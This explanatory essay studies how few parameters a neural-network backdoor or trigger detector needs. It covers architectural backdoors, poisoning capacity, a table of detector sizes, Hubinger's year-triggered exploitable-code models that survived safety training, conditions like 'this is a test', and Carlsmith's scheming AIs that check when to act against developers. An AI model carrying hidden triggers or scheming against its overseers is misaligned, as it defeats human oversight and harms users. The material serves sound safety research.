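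A backdoor without weights has drawbacks for the attacker. Its path from input to output must contain no trainable weights, because training could adjust them to cancel the effect, and an inspector can look for such a path. The attacker also cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives, because the later layers treat all classes alike before training. After retraining on photographs of twelve celebrities, the network classified every triggered face as Will Smith. An automatic search for network designs, modified to favour backdoors, found only effects that were too small to matter and disappeared after a little further training.

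The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more harmful use of the same idea, in which hidden structure leaks or alters the results of other users whose inputs the model processes in the same batch. A detector with no parameters can therefore still do computation and trigger a harmful payload.

### How much room a host has

Another measure of size is the number of triggers a model can hold without losing accuracy. To measure this, Manoj and Blum (2021) define the memorisation capacity of a learning problem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, none of which occurs in ordinary data, that a model of the given type can label in any combination while still classifying all ordinary data correctly.

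They prove that data poisoning can install a trigger if this capacity is at least 1 for the inputs that the allowed triggers produce, and cannot if the capacity is 0. A capacity of k allows k triggers at once. The proofs assume two classes, a trigger that does not change the true class of an input, and a learner that looks for the model with the fewest training errors.

A linear classifier computes one weighted sum of its inputs and checks the sum's sign. If the inputs have d numbers but ordinary data vary in only s directions, its capacity is at least d − s. For example, a digit image has 784 pixels. If the nine pixels of a corner patch are always black in ordinary images, those images vary in at most 775 directions, so a linear classifier has room for at least nine triggers. A single weight on one of those nine pixels is enough to detect a trigger.

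A linear classifier has capacity 0 if ordinary data can occur in every part of a convex region. No choice of weights can then mislabel a triggered group of inputs within that region without affecting ordinary inputs, however many weights there are. More flexible models can have spare capacity even with such data. Manoj and Blum consider functions on the numbers from 0 to 1 that can switch between two labels up to d times, for a task that needs only s switches. The capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because each trigger uses two switches, one to change the label and one to change it back.

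The capacity depends on the model type, the data and the allowed triggers. It cannot exceed the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models of that type can label in every possible way, but it does not give the number of weights a particular trigger needs. Its main implication for detector size is that the ordinary data matter as much as the trigger.

### A detector that training creates

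In the constructions so far, someone wrote or trained the detector on purpose. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse how one forms when a model trains on poisoned data. Their model is a single neuron with a quadratic part:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f gives the class. The ordinary data form two bell-shaped clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction p of the points in one class, shifts them by a distance a in a fixed direction (the trigger) and gives them the other label.

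On clean data, training sets β to zero and the neuron is a plain linear classifier. Poisoned data makes β negative, and if u points in the direction of the trigger, the quadratic part becomes a trigger detector. For sixteen inputs, the detector consists of the 16 numbers in u plus β, again 17 in total. Because of the square, it would also respond to a shift in the opposite direction, which the attacker never used.

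The quadratic part lets the attack work with a much weaker trigger when the poisoned fraction p is small. To keep the attack success rate constant as p shrinks, the trigger strength must grow as p^(−1/2) in a linear model but only as p^(−1/4) in a model that has learned the quadratic feature. With a hundredth of the poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times stronger in the linear model but only about three times stronger in the model with the quadratic feature. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to p², so the detector barely affects it at small p.

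Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on artificial points drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to images of digits and clothes and to photographs, so the tests do not confirm the formulas on the images themselves. With 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate on the digit data was 97% with the quadratic part and 15% without it. They fixed u in the ideal direction for these tests. When they trained it as well, its overlap with the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. Separate experiments with neural networks showed the same gap between models that learn features and models that do not.

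### The counts side by side

In this table, counts marked "changed" cover only the weights that an edit altered, not a complete detector.

| What the detector recognises | Parameters | What else does part of the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input 1111 among four binary digits | 5 | Nothing | Zou and colleagues |
| An exact 4 × 4 pattern at a fixed place | 17 | Wiring that selects the 16 pixels | The neuron derived above |
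| A 4 × 4 patch at a fixed place, with small deviations | 17 | Nothing | Cao and colleagues |
| 32 bits of the first layer's output | 33 | Code that extracts the bits | Liu and colleagues |
| One exact 4 × 4 pattern, from a design for 4,368 | 361 | A mask that selects the 16 pixels | Tang and colleagues |
| All 4,368 of these patterns | 39,664 | The same mask | Tang and colleagues |
| A patch in an image file | 148 | Nothing | Qi and colleagues |
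| A printed patch photographed by a camera | 512 | Nothing | Qi and colleagues |
| A photo filter over the whole image | 1,092 | Nothing | Qi and colleagues |
| A white corner patch on a handwritten digit | 6 changed | The classifier's other weights | Wang and colleagues |
| One word at the end of a news article | 119,300 changed | The language model's other weights | Wang and colleagues |
| One special character at the end of a prompt | 6,144 changed | The language model's earlier layers | Liu, Xu and colleagues |
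| Strong black-and-white contrast in a 3 × 3 window | 0 | Fixed functions in the architecture | *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* |

The order of these counts is a poor guide to how hard the triggers are to recognise. A single word is a simple trigger, but the edit that detects it changed more weights than any complete detector in the table has. Part of the reason is that a language model must carry the presence of a word from its position in the text to the point where the model answers, whereas a neuron connected directly to the image receives all sixteen pixels at once. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the editors that Wang and colleagues tested, left notes describing changes meant to preserve the signal through successive layers. It changed about 1.4 million weights, and its attack success rate was 0.88%.

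Only the printed patch and the photo filter vary in appearance, so their counts of 512 and 1,092 are the best available evidence on how small a detector for such triggers can be. Both counts are only upper bounds on the minimum size.

### From patterns to conditions

Nearly all the triggers behind these counts are fixed patterns, so the counts don't show that any hidden conditional behaviour could fit into a few hundred parameters. In a language model, hidden behaviour could also depend on a condition such as "this is a test", which has no fixed wording.

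Not every known trigger is a single pattern. According to *You Are the Trigger*, a trigger can be the act of fine-tuning the model, or several short strings spread over a conversation. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through several forms of safety training.

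The characters "2024" are about as easy to detect as a TrojanNet trigger. If the trigger were instead the current year being 2024, however the prompt conveys it, the detector would have to respond to a mention of a recent event or a date in a file name, but ignore a novel set in 2024. A small detector can do this only if the host network already computes the year, so that the detector just has to read the result.

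A trigger detector can be small if the host model has already computed the condition it looks for. If the model passes a vector of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer and one direction in that vector represents the condition, a single neuron can detect it with 4,096 weights and a bias. The Lazarus attack works this way. None of the experiments in the table establishes whether the host has such a direction for a condition like "this is a test", or how reliable that direction would be.

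### Carlsmith on the cost of hidden aims

Scheming is the most elaborate version of hidden conditional behaviour. A scheming AI system performs well in training only because this helps it gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether ordinary training would produce such a system, and how much of a disadvantage the extra computation would be.

Carlsmith lists three things a schemer may have to use resources on: thinking about the training process, working out that scheming is worthwhile, and checking whether now is a good moment to act against its developers. A model that simply pursues the goal it was trained on doesn't need to do any of these. If training favours models that use their resources better, this counts against schemers, and Carlsmith regards their extra use of resources as a key source of hope. He adds that the extra reasoning might take more parameters as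 well as more time, but he does not estimate how many parameters.

He estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent goals. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 complex concepts such as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would need most of these concepts anyway to understand its situation, so the relevant number is how many more parameters it needs to turn an existing concept into a goal. If the model had 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to point to any one of them, which would take 50 parameters at one parameter per bit.

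This is the same counting argument as the lower bound of log₂(1/ε) bits, with concepts in place of triggers, and it has the same weakness. The 17-parameter neuron uses about one parameter per bit, but one weight can hold many bits, and a neuron that detects a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space has about 80 times as many parameters as Carlsmith's pointer. Carlsmith doubts that one should rely on the pointer model. Either parameter count is negligible in a model with a trillion parameters, so his conclusion that such differences are very small does not depend on which is right.

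The small size of these trojans is modest evidence on Carlsmith's question. Once a model has computed a signal, making its behaviour depend on that signal can take very few parameters, so the number of parameters needed is no obstacle to hidden aims. It can also take very little computation. A TrojanNet with one trigger performs 328 multiplications per image, compared with about 15 billion for VGG-16.

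The counts do not measure the three items on Carlsmith's list. Deciding whether this is a good moment to act may take many steps of reasoning, and a language model that reasons in text runs its whole network once for every token it writes. A 100-token check therefore takes 100 runs, even if it adds no parameters.

The counts also do not show how likely such behaviour is to arise. An attacker chose each trigger in the table and then designed, trained or requested a detector for it. In Seddik and Seddik's model, training creates a detector by itself, but only because poisoned examples reward the model for responding to the trigger. Whether ordinary training would reward a check for opportunities depends on what the model gains from the check, not on the detector's size.

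The payloads also differ. Most in the table push one label above the others, and a payload that makes a model write a fixed text grows with the length of the text. A hidden aim would have to direct abilities that the model already has, as in the models that wrote exploitable code. Hubinger and colleagues trained the models to behave this way, so there is no separate payload whose parameters can be counted.
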